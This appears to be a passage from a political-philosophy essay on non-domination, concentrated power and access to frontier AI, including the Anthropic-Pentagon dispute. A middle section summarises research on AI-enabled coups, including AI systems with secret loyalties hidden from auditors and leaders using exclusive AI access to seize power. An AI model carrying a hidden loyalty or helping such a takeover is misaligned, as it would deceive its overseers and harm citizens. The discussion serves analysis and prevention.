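Frank Lovett, who often writes with Pettit, thinks that non-domination requires less. In *What counts as arbitrary power?*, he departs from the usual republican account and holds that power is arbitrary to the extent that it is not reliably constrained by effective rules, procedures or goals that everyone concerned knows about. People need not have had any say in the rules. A tax authority that always followed published rules would not dominate taxpayers, even if an unelected commission had written them.

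This has practical advantages. It is easier to check whether officials follow a rule than whether millions of people share control of it. Foreigners who pay tax but can't vote would also have some protection. But the rules might openly single out a minority for investigation. Lovett could call that unjust without calling it domination. Pettit would usually suspect domination by whoever made the rules, because if people in the minority had equal influence over the legislature, it probably wouldn't have passed them.

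An AI can also let officials follow a rule on paper without being constrained by it. If the rule is "We investigate the 1% of returns with the highest risk scores", officials could change the scoring overnight and no taxpayer would know. Since Lovett requires rules that everyone knows about, the authority would need to disclose at least which factors the score may use and have someone independent confirm that it uses no others.

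In a later book, *The Well-Ordered Republic*, Lovett drops the ambiguous term "arbitrary power" and asks whether power is under "suitable control". According to Effert's review, *Lovett*, one sign of such control is that others can ignore the possibility of abuse. If employers never need to wonder whether a woman's husband will stop her from taking a job, domineering husbands have become "ignorable", even though some still exist. Similarly, if banks refuse loans to prominent critics of the tax authority because it might ruin them, the authority's power is not yet under suitable control.

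Automation might even reduce domination, because a system that applies the same criteria to everyone leaves less room for an inspector's grudge. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) discusses a 2022 argument for this view by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who note that algorithms have no will of their own and aren't affected by hunger or mood. But they accept that an algorithm may transmit the will of its makers, so citizens need equal influence over the people in charge of it. The tax system would shift much of the local inspectors' power to the few people who could alter the model, which is an improvement only if those few are easier to watch than thousands of inspectors.

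### Power that nobody is likely to use

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer deny that unused power reduces freedom in the way Pettit claims. They think freedom depends on which actions, and which combinations of actions, others will prevent. A slave who must flatter his master can't both speak his mind and avoid punishment, so he lacks a combination of actions that a free person has. This explains what is wrong with slavery without a special idea of domination. On this view, a person's freedom depends on how probable interference is. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could easily rule his neighbours but has no wish to and goes to live alone in the hills. It seems strange to say his neighbours are unfree because he exists.

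If Carter and Kramer are right, a tax authority with an excellent record and honest staff might reduce freedom very little, however good its AI. Their approach also helps set priorities. A small chance that an official will misuse the system matters less than a common error that freezes thousands of bank accounts.

Lovett and Pettit reply that republicans care about probability too. Republicans want protections that make interference unlikely even if the powerful person turns hostile, whereas a low overall probability may depend entirely on that person staying kind. Pettit adds that being in someone's power is a ground for concern separate from how likely they are to harm you, and it remains even when harm is unlikely.

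The giant is a hard case for this reply. For governments, though, the two approaches lead to much the same recommendations, because nobody can be confident that officials will stay benevolent. If each year carried an independent 1% chance that a government would turn its AI on its critics, the chance over 20 years would be about 18%. Dissidents, unpopular minorities and other likely targets would face a higher risk than the average citizen. A believer in non-interference would therefore also want checks on the tax authority, although perhaps cheaper ones.

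### Whether the people would dominate instead

Simpson argues that nobody could ever be free in Pettit's sense. Suppose three kind masters are each too weak to control a slave alone, but any two could do it together. The slave does as he likes only because they have not joined forces, so by republican reasoning they jointly dominate him. By the same reasoning, everyone is dominated, because everyone lives among people who could join forces against them.

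Simpson illustrates this with a Dalit, a member of a group once called "untouchable", who draws water from a well that higher castes also use. If the villagers have sincerely given up their prejudice, he doesn't need to worry. But only their convictions protect him, and republicans hold that good will is not enough protection.

The same difficulty affects control of the state. Citizens need enough joint power to resist their government, but with that power they could also crush any individual citizen. So either the state or the people as a whole will dominate individuals. Simpson concludes that freedom must depend partly on civic virtue, meaning that people must restrain themselves as well as one another.

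According to Lovett and Pettit, a group has the power to interfere only if its members could interfere as things stand. Two people who live near a park might both be willing to attack a jogger, and might succeed together, but they can't act together unless each knows that the other is willing and both know of a plan. The customers in a racist café do have this power over a black visitor, because they all know that if one of them tells the visitor to leave, the others will support the demand.

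Pettit has since added that a constitution gives the people ready-made plans for replacing a government or taking it to court, but no plan for persecuting a neighbour. The rules of the road similarly help drivers coordinate to avoid collisions, but not to attack cyclists.

This is a reasonable answer, but it assumes that would-be attackers struggle to find allies and agree on a plan. AI may make both easier. A public model that found willing accomplices and planned the attack would give some now harmless collections of people a real power to interfere, and a model that could do an accomplice's work would let one person attack alone. This is a reason to restrict such capabilities. However, citizens also need to find allies in order to resist a government, and officials with exclusive access to an AI could use it to keep their opponents apart.

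Lovett and Pettit concede that people may have good reason to fear a group that is close to gaining such a power but does not yet dominate them. The same must be true of a government about to acquire a new AI, so citizens have reason to demand checks before it does.

### Rank as well as power

In *The Pecking Order* (2023), the philosopher Niko Kolodny proposes that the real complaint is about inferiority, or standing below another person in a social hierarchy. As Pettit describes this account, someone can be inferior because another person has power over them, they have less power than others over third parties, or they get less regard for no good reason. Such inequalities are less objectionable, or not objectionable at all, if they are brief, limited or easy to escape.

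Kolodny's account explains a complaint about vetted access that non-domination does not. Suppose a developer approves one security researcher and turns down another who is just as skilled and trustworthy. The approved researcher gains no power to interfere with the other. But if clients and colleagues treat approval as a mark of superior worth, the rejected researcher loses standing. Easy reapplication would reduce this harm, as would a public statement that approval reflects only security arrangements.

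On Kolodny's view, only individuals can be superior or inferior to one another, so a state can't rank above a person, but its officials can. Several conditions would stop officials' power from making them superiors. The power must exist for impersonal reasons, and officials must use it only for those reasons. Their decisions must also apply to themselves. Citizens must have equal opportunity to influence those decisions, and officials must answer to citizens for what they do. For the tax authority, these conditions suggest a simple test of whether the system examines the returns of ministers and tax inspectors as closely as everyone else's.

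Kolodny also objects that republicans worry about what might happen in an imaginary world when they should attend to this one. Pettit replies that having power over someone is a fact about this world, even while nobody uses the power. He also objects that Kolodny's account lets good attitudes end inferiority without any change in the law. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, Nora would no longer be inferior if Torvald were entirely well-meaning and perhaps regretted having the power, even though she would still depend on his staying that way.

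Pettit's objection is persuasive when only the government has powerful AI, because humble and courteous officials could still have a dangerous system. Kolodny's concern is better treated as an additional test, because an arrangement with excellent checks on power might still divide citizens into trusted and untrusted classes.

### The developer as gatekeeper

A company that decides who may use a capability could also be a dominating power. Refusing to sell something isn't usually interference, but Pettit thinks it can be. A pharmacist who refuses an urgently needed medicine for no good reason interferes with the patient, and being the only doctor in the area is a source of power. Whether the company dominates people therefore depends largely on how badly they need the capability and whether they can get it elsewhere.

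Anthropic's power to withdraw access "in our sole discretion" nearly fits Pettit's phrase "with impunity and at will". This power hardly dominates a hobbyist who wants to experiment with exploits, but it comes much closer to dominating a small security firm that would lose its customers without Mythos. If OpenAI also refuses access, the firm has nowhere else to go and might reasonably avoid criticising either company in public. The eyeball test would detect that problem even if neither company had ever punished a critic.

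The firm can still be dominated even though it agreed to the terms. Pettit argues that a relationship that began with a free contract can be dominating, because domination depends on the power the relationship gives one side afterwards.

Developers also have power over the people they do admit. Hamilton argues that social media and digital advertising companies dominate their users, because they can influence what people do and think while users have few ways to hold them to account. One of Hamilton's examples is a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that advertisements on other devices do not reveal his plan. He resembles the slave who adjusts his behaviour to suit the master, but the comparison is strained because he can visit a jeweller instead and a spoiled surprise is a small harm. A developer that could quietly change the advice its model gave to voters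 or judges would be a stronger example.

One response is to let the public help write the rules. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) examine whether experts or the people affected should decide what norms an AI follows. They think the most promising argument for involving the public is that doing so would prevent illegitimate coercion, but they doubt that the argument succeeds as it stands. Supporters must show, among other things, that a model's norms can coerce its users and that public participation would make this coercion legitimate. Steingrüber and Baum lean towards combining expert judgement with public input and adding safeguards against any body monopolising AI. A similar mix would suit access decisions. Experts can judge whether an applicant's computers are secure, but the public has a better claim to decide whether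 independent researchers should be eligible.

Handing the decision to a government would solve part of the problem, because courts can review what officials do and voters can remove the people responsible. Abiri argues that recognised public institutions should set the rules for consequential AI, explain them in terms local people understand, and guarantee impartial review of decisions.

Yet a government can be a worse master than a company. It can fine and imprison people, and an applicant it refuses can't try a competitor. If it also uses the capability itself, it has an interest in keeping others out, much as a company has an interest in favouring good customers. Abiri warns that agencies that automate their decisions may stop giving comprehensible reasons or keeping records that a court could review. Pettit makes the more basic point that officials dominate the public when nobody can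 appeal against them. If the decision moved from Anthropic to a ministry and applicants had no right of appeal, domination by a private company (dominium) would only be replaced with domination by the state (imperium).

Having a company and a government share the decision does not prevent domination. Anthropic and the American government review applications for Specialized Access together. If they refuse a hospital's security team, each can blame the other. The team needs to know which of them refused and why, and someone independent of both must be able to reverse the refusal.

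A foreign applicant has even less protection. Hamilton emphasises that AI companies operate across borders while the bodies that might hold them accountable are mostly national. A hospital in Nairobi has no vote in the United States and perhaps no right to sue there. Lovett's standard is more useful to the hospital than Pettit's, because published rules that really bind the gatekeeper could protect the hospital even though it had no part in making them.

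## Judging the risk of concentrated power

A government that could dominate its citizens still depends on them. It needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to do the paperwork, and workers whose taxes pay for both. Any of them can refuse, work slowly or talk to a journalist. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days.

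Surveillance takes people too. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff in a country of some 16 million, plus well over 100,000 informants. For a government to check on each of 50 million adults for one minute a day, it would need about 146,000 people working 40 hours a week, and some of them would probably object or leak. If an AI model worked at the same speed, about 35,000 copies running around the clock could do the job, with a few officials in charge.

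Weapons and tools that only states had in the past did less to free rulers from needing other people's consent. Governments still needed analysts to study spy satellite photographs and crews to operate tanks. If AI can do their work, a ruler no longer needs their consent.

AI can't yet replace an army. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic told the American Defense Department in early 2026 that its model Claude could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and kill targets without human control. But AI is already good at much office work, such as reading messages and matching records, so rulers may stop needing officials well before they stop needing soldiers.

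### How exclusive access could lead to a coup

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country. They have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, weapons design, hacking and persuasion. They identify three risk factors:

- Singular loyalty. Leaders openly replace their staff with AI systems that obey them. For example, an army might train its robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first when they conflict.
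- Secret loyalty. An AI appears to serve an institution but really works for someone else. A chief executive could have a company's AI systems build this loyalty into their successors, until an army buys one.
- Exclusive access. A few executives or officials have far better AI than everyone else, perhaps because they demanded it on security grounds.

Differential access is most directly relevant to the risk from exclusive access, and exclusive access also makes both kinds of AI loyalty easier to arrange. A president could ask the AI how to get obedient systems into the army, and an executive could hide an AI's secret loyalty from auditors who have only weaker AI.

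In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state moves all frontier AI development into a new agency, citing national security, and gains personal access to its models. He uses them to win landslide elections with finely tuned messages, watch the population and take selected opponents to court. He then stages a cyberattack, blames a foreign power and claims emergency powers. Eventually he is strong enough to dissolve the legislature without having replaced any soldiers. In another scenario, officials with exclusive hacking tools seize part of an automated army. That may be enough, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

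These scenarios are illustrations, and nobody knows how likely they are. If a plot needed five steps to succeed and each had an even chance, it would work about 3% of the time, assuming the steps were independent. But the same AI would help with all of them, so the chance could be higher.

Exclusive access to powerful AI might not last long enough for a coup, because AI capabilities spread quickly. In the cyber tests of 2026, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only about four to seven months. But Forethought expects a lead of a few months to matter much more once AI can do AI research, because progress would speed up. A project's leaders might also conceal how good their models were.

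Forethought recommends that AI systems obey the law and refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty into a model. It also recommends that no individual command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that several independent developers supply military AI. Auditors should be able to inspect a model's training data and code, and security measures should restrain senior executives as well as junior staff.

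Developers should also share capabilities, but not all in the same way. Ideally, Forethought would like the public to have AI that can do general intellectual work and plan strategy. If that were too dangerous, developers should still share it with many of their own staff, auditors, and both the executive and the legislature. Powerful hacking tools should first be used to secure critical systems, while several people monitor their use. Preventing a coup therefore doesn't require giving every citizen access to every capability. A determined leader could remove some of these safeguards, but Forethought thinks many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity.

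### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose their influence without anyone plotting to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people shape governments and economies not only by voting, striking and boycotting, but also because their labour is necessary. Pay for work has made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century. A state funded by taxes on wages has more reason to keep its workers healthy, educated and reasonably content than one funded by taxes on AI companies' profits.

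Competition could cause people to lose influence. A company that insists on slow human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and the winners can use some of their profits to shape policy and public opinion. People might grow richer throughout, which would make their loss of influence harder to notice.

The governments of some oil-rich countries are not very accountable to their citizens, perhaps for a similar reason. Norway is an exception, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive such a change if they exist beforehand. The argument also depends on AI outperforming people in nearly every role, whereas earlier machines took over particular tasks and people could move into others.

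If Kulveit and colleagues are right, giving every citizen an excellent model would not be enough to preserve their influence. A worker could use it to write a better letter to her representative, but the government still wouldn't need her work or her taxes. She would need influence that did not depend on her being useful, such as secure voting rights or part ownership of AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues think nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

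### The danger from many hands

The opposing case begins with the harm that private individuals could do. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, but Bostrom thinks this may be luck.

Nuclear weapons need materials that are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have built a bomb by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Nearly everyone would have refrained, but among billions of people, some would have destroyed cities.

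According to the hypothesis, continued technological progress will eventually make such devastation extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. At present, states cannot reliably prevent individuals from committing acts that almost everyone condemns. No institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that a few would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it.

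This points towards strong preventive policing. Punishment would come too late, so the police would have to notice the preparations. Bostrom imagines an extreme version in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI flags suspicious behaviour. He recognises that a tyrant could misuse such a system. He does not claim to know that the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

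Withholding an AI model is much milder than watching everyone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues for withholding dangerous AI by comparing it with the ingredients of weapons of mass destruction, which even rival states have tried to keep from terrorists. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the AI data company Scale AI. They want governments to keep track of advanced AI chips, developers to protect model weights from theft, and models to have safeguards against uses such as engineering a pandemic.

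*Superintelligence Strategy* opposes giving one state unlimited power. It predicts that the great powers will deter one another from trying to dominate through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that looks likely to succeed. This might restrain what a government does abroad, but it would do little to protect its own citizens from it.

Others go further and want the United States to race for superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at almost everything, to gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply in *The Manhattan Trap* that an AI able to overpower rival states would also give whoever controlled it unprecedented power at home. A race would have to be fast and secret, which would leave the public out. Their reply means that a government can't describe its AI as strong enough to defeat a nuclear power and then dismiss domestic abuse as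 far-fetched. It doesn't count against keeping virus designs from terrorists.

### What each side has to assume

Suppose 100 million people have a dangerous capability, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 10% a year. Now suppose only ten leaders have it, and each has a 1% chance per year of using it to seize power. The chance that at least one of them does so is also about 10% a year. The figures are invented, but they show that restricting a capability to a few people isn't safer if those few are much more likely to misuse it.

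Supporters of restriction have to assume that one person could do enormous harm before anyone could respond, that restriction would keep the capability from anyone who would do such harm, and that officials would stay accountable. People who fear concentrated power have to assume that AI could replace enough soldiers and officials, that its owners would stay ahead for long enough, and that wider access would help those who resist more than those who attack.

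Some AI capabilities are more dangerous when widely available, and others when only a few people have them. Virus design belongs to the first group, because giving a hospital the same model does not stop an infection from spreading. Planning a political campaign and finding loopholes in a constitution belong to the second, because opponents who can do these equally well can respond. A government could reasonably withhold help designing viruses from the public and nearly all officials while insisting that planning tools be widely available. Writing software exploits is harder to classify, since attackers and defenders both depend on it.

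How long the damage lasts also matters. A pandemic might kill millions, but the survivors could usually rebuild. Forethought warns that a ruler whose AI systems never disobey might stay in power indefinitely. However, publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, while courts or voters can lift a restriction on access, as long as the government still obeys them.

### Whether public access would restrain the state

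If everyone had powerful AI, groups of citizens could plausibly keep one another and the government in check, but this idea is largely untested and depends on what the AI can do.

| Capability | How citizens could use it against abuse | What else they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing | Repeat an agency's decisions and look for unequal treatment | The agency's records and the version of the model it used |
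| Legal defence | Fight weak charges that people now give in to | Independent courts whose judgments officials obey |
| Secure communication | Find flaws in their own phones and messaging apps | Manufacturers willing to fix the flaws |
| Investigation | Search contracts, accounts and leaked files for wrongdoing | Documents, and freedom to publish what they find |
| Writing exploits | Break into government systems | A lawful reason, which they would rarely have |
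| Designing weapons | Threaten or fight officials | Factories and materials, of which the state has far more |

Auditing, legal defence, secure communication and investigation let citizens expose abuse without giving any of them the power to injure thousands of people. Much of this work needs only a good general model, so citizens can still hold the state to account without access to exploits and weapons. Withholding an entire frontier model would do much more damage. But a journalist who suspects that the police have put spyware on her phone may need to analyse malware, which general models sometimes refuse to do, so she should have a quick way to get approval.

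Better evidence has little effect on a government that jails journalists and ignores judges. Public access to powerful AI is most useful while rulers still need votes and willing officials. If AI replaced most of those officials, there might be nobody left inside the government for an exposé to persuade.

Permission to use a model is also different from having the computing power to run many copies of it, and permission matters more for tasks that need few copies. Checking on 50 million adults took about 35,000 copies in the earlier example. Thirty-four copies, each reading a page a minute, could get through a 2,000-page bill in an hour. A small opposition party could afford to search the bill that way for a clause that lets a minister cancel elections, even though it could never run enough copies to match the surveillance.

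Computing power matters more when the result depends on the volume of AI output, such as when a ruling party uses AI to send every voter a different message and answer every reply. A government with most of the country's AI chips could overwhelm its critics without denying anyone access to a model. Forethought therefore wants developers to disclose how they use their computing power, as well as what their models can do. A country could also reserve some publicly funded computing power for universities, courts and the legislature.

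### The gap inside the state

Most citizens rely on legislators, judges, journalists and opposition parties to scrutinize the government for them. If only the executive has frontier AI, these people keep their formal powers but find them harder to use. Suppose a committee asks why an agency stopped inspecting certain factories, and the agency uses its AI to write an accurate 10,000-page answer that gives the real reason on just one page. With only three researchers and no comparable model, the committee will probably never find it.

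Giving the whole legislature access may not solve this, because in parliamentary systems the government usually controls the majority. The opposition needs its own accounts, and ministers must not be able to read the questions it asks. A judge deciding whether officials broke the law shouldn't rely on a system those officials control. The judge could instead appoint an expert who uses another developer's model and shows both parties the questions and answers.

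Wider access increases risk, since every new user might leak a model or lose control of it. But a budget committee doesn't need a model that can write exploits. A few auditors with security clearance could handle the most dangerous capabilities, provided that the executive couldn't dismiss them at will.

In August 2025, Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the American government, announced an agreement to supply Claude Gov to all three branches. Forethought recommends this kind of sharing. However, an executive agency made the agreement, so whether Congress and the courts had access depended partly on the executive's relations with one company. Six months later, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

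Trump set out a wider policy on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It requires security agencies to make the most advanced AI models broadly available to their staff "without delay". The agencies must also plan new high-security computing facilities and buy models from several developers, which would make them less dependent on any one company.

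The memorandum does not order anyone to withhold models from the public. Trump wanted to close the "capability gap" between the public and the national security workforce, apparently because slow purchasing had left officials behind. That aim is reasonable, but the same agencies can develop their own AI, and a separate executive order lets the government see some models before their release, so officials could easily end up with more capable AI than the public has.

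The memorandum forbids agencies to use AI to censor free speech or conduct unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for obeying these limits. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's assurances about civil liberties as "lip service". Trump addressed the memorandum to 15 officials, all in the executive branch. Agencies that make exceptions to its contracting rules must tell two White House advisers, but it requires no reports to Congress and creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. Congress can still hold hearings and control spending, and people can still sue under other laws. But oversight within the executive is weakest when the danger comes from the person at the top, which is the case Forethought worries about.

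### Whether a company should be able to refuse

Governments still need developers, so a developer can check a government's power by refusing some of its requests. Anthropic tested this in its dispute with the Defense Department.

The department's contract terms for Claude allowed some offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits or see how the department used the model. In autumn 2025 the department demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

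On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to back down or be labelled a supply chain risk, a designation for suppliers that might expose the government to dangers such as spying or sabotage. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits. On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

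The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and their appointees should make military decisions within the law. Hegseth said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. This argument has considerable merit. Voters cannot remove Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Forethought lists the leaders of AI projects among the people most likely to stage a coup. A soldier also shouldn't have to wonder whether a company in San Francisco will switch off a system during a battle.

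Amodei replied that Anthropic understood how its models fail and did not think Claude was safe for either use. The company also argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways existing law was not written to address", so a promise to stay within the law might not protect Americans much. It accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier, which makes its refusal closer to declining a job than to vetoing a military operation.

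NSPM-11 favours the Pentagon's position. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or significantly change a system their staff depend on without the government's approval. Agencies must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. According to Fudan University, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis tied the rule about disabling systems to the Anthropic dispute.

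It is sensible for the government to prevent a sudden shutdown, but it can do so and still accept limits that both sides agreed in advance. Forethought regards these limits as a useful safeguard because a government cannot change them alone. That safeguard disappears if the government insists on "all lawful uses" in every contract and enough developers accept.

The courts have disagreed about how far the government may go. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and denied it a fair process. She held that the department was free to choose another supplier but not to punish a critic. The government no longer relied on its claim that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door after delivery. Lin also noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security days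 before he called it a danger, and that the department kept negotiating with it afterwards.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result in a separate case under another law, voting two to one to let the Pentagon keep the designation. The majority thought Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from doing national security work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law treats "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of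 restrictions" as that kind of risk.

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Lin's ruling was still in effect when the appeals court decided. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, reported that the request was still pending on 20 November and expected the court to grant it.

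A large developer can usually bear the loss of one customer, but few would refuse if they could also lose business with other agencies and every defence contractor. When the appeals judges declined to suspend the designation in April, they weighed the military's needs against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That comparison leaves out the Americans whom the contract terms would have protected from surveillance.

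Those Americans shouldn't have to depend on either Amodei or Hegseth. Congress could limit AI surveillance and autonomous weapons by law. "All lawful uses" would then exclude whatever Congress had banned, no matter which company supplied the model.

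## Comparing the case with weapons and dangerous materials

Governments kept dangerous things from their citizens long before AI, and both sides of the argument cite those cases. Supporters of restriction point out that hardly anyone wants citizens to own nuclear warheads. Opponents may compare a restricted model to a confiscated rifle. Such comparisons are useful only if they cover the whole arrangement and not just how frightening the object is. Five questions bring out most of what matters:

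- What exactly did the holder withhold?
- Why?
- What did the people who went without get in return?
- What bound the holder?
- How did the arrangement fail?

A person who can't own a warhead loses almost nothing, whereas a person who can't use a frontier model loses a translator, a tutor and an adviser. The ban on owning warheads is therefore a precedent for withholding only the small part of a model's capabilities that is as dangerous as a warhead and as useless to ordinary people.

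### The monopoly of force

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic argument for a state with overwhelming force. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that without a common power to fear, people would live in constant danger from one another. Each therefore has reason to give up the right to use force as they see fit, if others do the same. In return they get protection, and their duty to obey lasts only as long as the ruler can provide it. Almost nothing else limits the ruler, although Hobbes held that people may resist anyone who tries to kill them.

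Locke, who saw political power as a trust, thought it foolish to accept an absolute ruler for protection from other people. He compared it to avoiding polecats and foxes but being content to be devoured by lions. He argued that people hand over the power to punish but keep the right to defend themselves when the law can't help in time. A traveller may therefore kill an armed robber on the highway, but must sue a man who merely refuses to return his money.

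In 1919 the German sociologist Max Weber defined the state as a community that successfully claims the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. He was describing what states are, though people sometimes quote the definition as a justification. The monopoly covers using force and permitting others to use it, not owning the means. Americans own hundreds of millions of guns, but American law still restricts when they may fire them. Similarly, a government can reserve the right to break into computers while letting others study how break-ins work.

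### Guns and self-defence

Guns resemble AI hacking tools in that honest people want them for protection and criminals want them for attack. The philosopher Hugh LaFollette (2000) argues that owning a gun is not a fundamental right, because a gun is only a means to people's ends, while free speech is part of living well. He still thinks people should be free to live as they wish if they don't harm others, so the state needs good evidence of harm before it interferes. In his view, the state has more reason to control guns than cars because guns are "inherently dangerous". Their makers design them to cause harm, whereas deaths are an unwanted side effect of driving.

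LaFollette finds the evidence for gun control fairly strong, since countries with more handguns tend to have more murders, though he accepts that culture explains part of the pattern. He doubts that a ban would work in the United States, where so many people own guns. He would treat handguns more like dynamite and make owners pay for any harm their guns cause, even if the owner had been careful and a thief fired the shot. Owners could buy insurance against this. A similar rule for AI would make a company or agency pay if someone stole its restricted model and did damage with it. The rule would encourage good security and compensate victims who never had access to the model, although no insurer could cover the damage from a pandemic.

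In *Is There a Right to Own a Gun?*, Michael Huemer (2003) defends gun ownership by imagining a killer who breaks into a house. The victim reaches for a gun, but another person in the house grabs it and runs away, and the killer stabs the victim to death. Huemer thinks taking the gun was almost as bad as murder, and that a government that bans guns does something comparable to the people who die for lack of one, even if it can't identify them beforehand. Most people who believe in rights think it wrong to murder one person to save several. Huemer concludes that, to be justified, a ban would have to save many times as many lives as were lost because of it.

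*Gun Control, the Right to Self-Defense, and Reasonable Beneficence to All* (2019) replies that a policy should be judged by each person's expected security, given what the government knows. Suppose that five people are murdered each year in a town with guns and four after a ban, and that one of the four would have survived with a gun. The ban saves two people but leads to the death of one. Huemer considers that ratio too low to justify the ban, but before it took effect, everyone could expect their risk of being murdered to fall by a fifth, so everyone had a reason to accept it.

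This reply is persuasive when people face similar risks and nobody knows who will need a gun. It is weaker for a woman whose violent former husband has threatened to kill her, and the 2019 article accepts that governments should do what they can to provide for special cases.

According to the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*, the philosopher Lester Hunt argues that if people have only a right to be kept safe, they have no right to act in their own defence once some agency makes them safe. The trustee argument for restricting AI has the same problem. Locke's example of the highway robber suggests a reasonable limit to that argument. A clinic can wait for a supplier to repair a minor flaw, but during an attack it needs tools that its own staff can use at once. Hugging Face's staff needed such tools when commercial models refused to analyse the records of a break-in.

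The evidence on how often guns protect people is poor. Huemer cites fifteen surveys that suggest an average of 1.8 million defensive uses a year in the United States, and the Heritage Foundation's *How Does an Armed People Secure a Free State?* gives 1.6 million from a 2021 survey. LaFollette points out that one prominent estimate, of 2.5 million, is based on a telephone survey in which about 1% of households reported a defensive use. If one in a hundred people who had never used a gun defensively said that they had, such a survey could produce the whole figure by mistake.

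The University of Oxford's *Practical Ethics* points out that comparing places with strict and lax gun laws also can't show what would happen if no private citizen had a gun, because under a strict law, law-abiding people may give up their guns while determined criminals do not. A study of AI restrictions would mislead in the same way if it did not check which attackers had found a substitute.

### Whether armed citizens deter tyranny

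Some defenders of gun ownership say that it protects people from their own government. LaFollette (2001), in *Controlling Guns*, replies that citizens would need howitzers or more destructive weapons to defeat a modern army, and few people want their neighbours to have those. If the aim is only to make oppression harder, rifles in locked cabinets might be enough, and a government could still ban handguns.

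International comparisons give the claim limited support. *Is there a Relationship between Guns and Freedom?* (Kopel, Moody and Nemerov, 2008) found that among 59 countries, those with more guns tended to have less corruption and more economic freedom. *Policy Analysis without Causal Identification* (Pepinsky, 2012) also found a modest link between gun ownership and freedom from state terror. But democracies terrorise their citizens less than dictatorships do, and Pepinsky suspects that democracy and wealth, not guns, explain most of the American record on state terror. *Can Guns Really Protect Us From Tyranny?* (The Dish, 2013) quotes the journalist Joshua Keating, who notes that Tunisians overthrew their dictator in 2011 with about one gun per thousand people. An uprising in Bahrain failed, although the country had nearly 250 per thousand.

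The evidence about rulers' weapons is better. Jacob Gerner Hariri and Asger Mose Wingender traced the spread of 29 military technologies, from small arms to combat helicopters, through every independent state between 1820 and 2010. The University of Copenhagen's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power* (2023) reports that the best-armed autocracies were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to become democratic in a given year than the worst-armed. If the yearly chances were 1% and 2.3%, for example, about 18% of the best-armed autocracies and 37% of the worst-armed would become democratic within 20 years.

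Citizens can also resist without matching the state's weapons. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that non-violent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. Weapons sometimes protected participants in non-violent campaigns. In 1957 in Monroe, North Carolina, armed black residents drove off Ku Klux Klan members who were threatening a civil rights leader's house. The town council then banned the Klan's motorcades, which the local police chief had been escorting.

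This suggests that limiting what rulers can do with AI may protect people more than giving everyone tools to attack the state. But people whom the police won't protect have a strong claim to defensive tools, such as ones that detect spyware or secure their messages.

### Nuclear secrets

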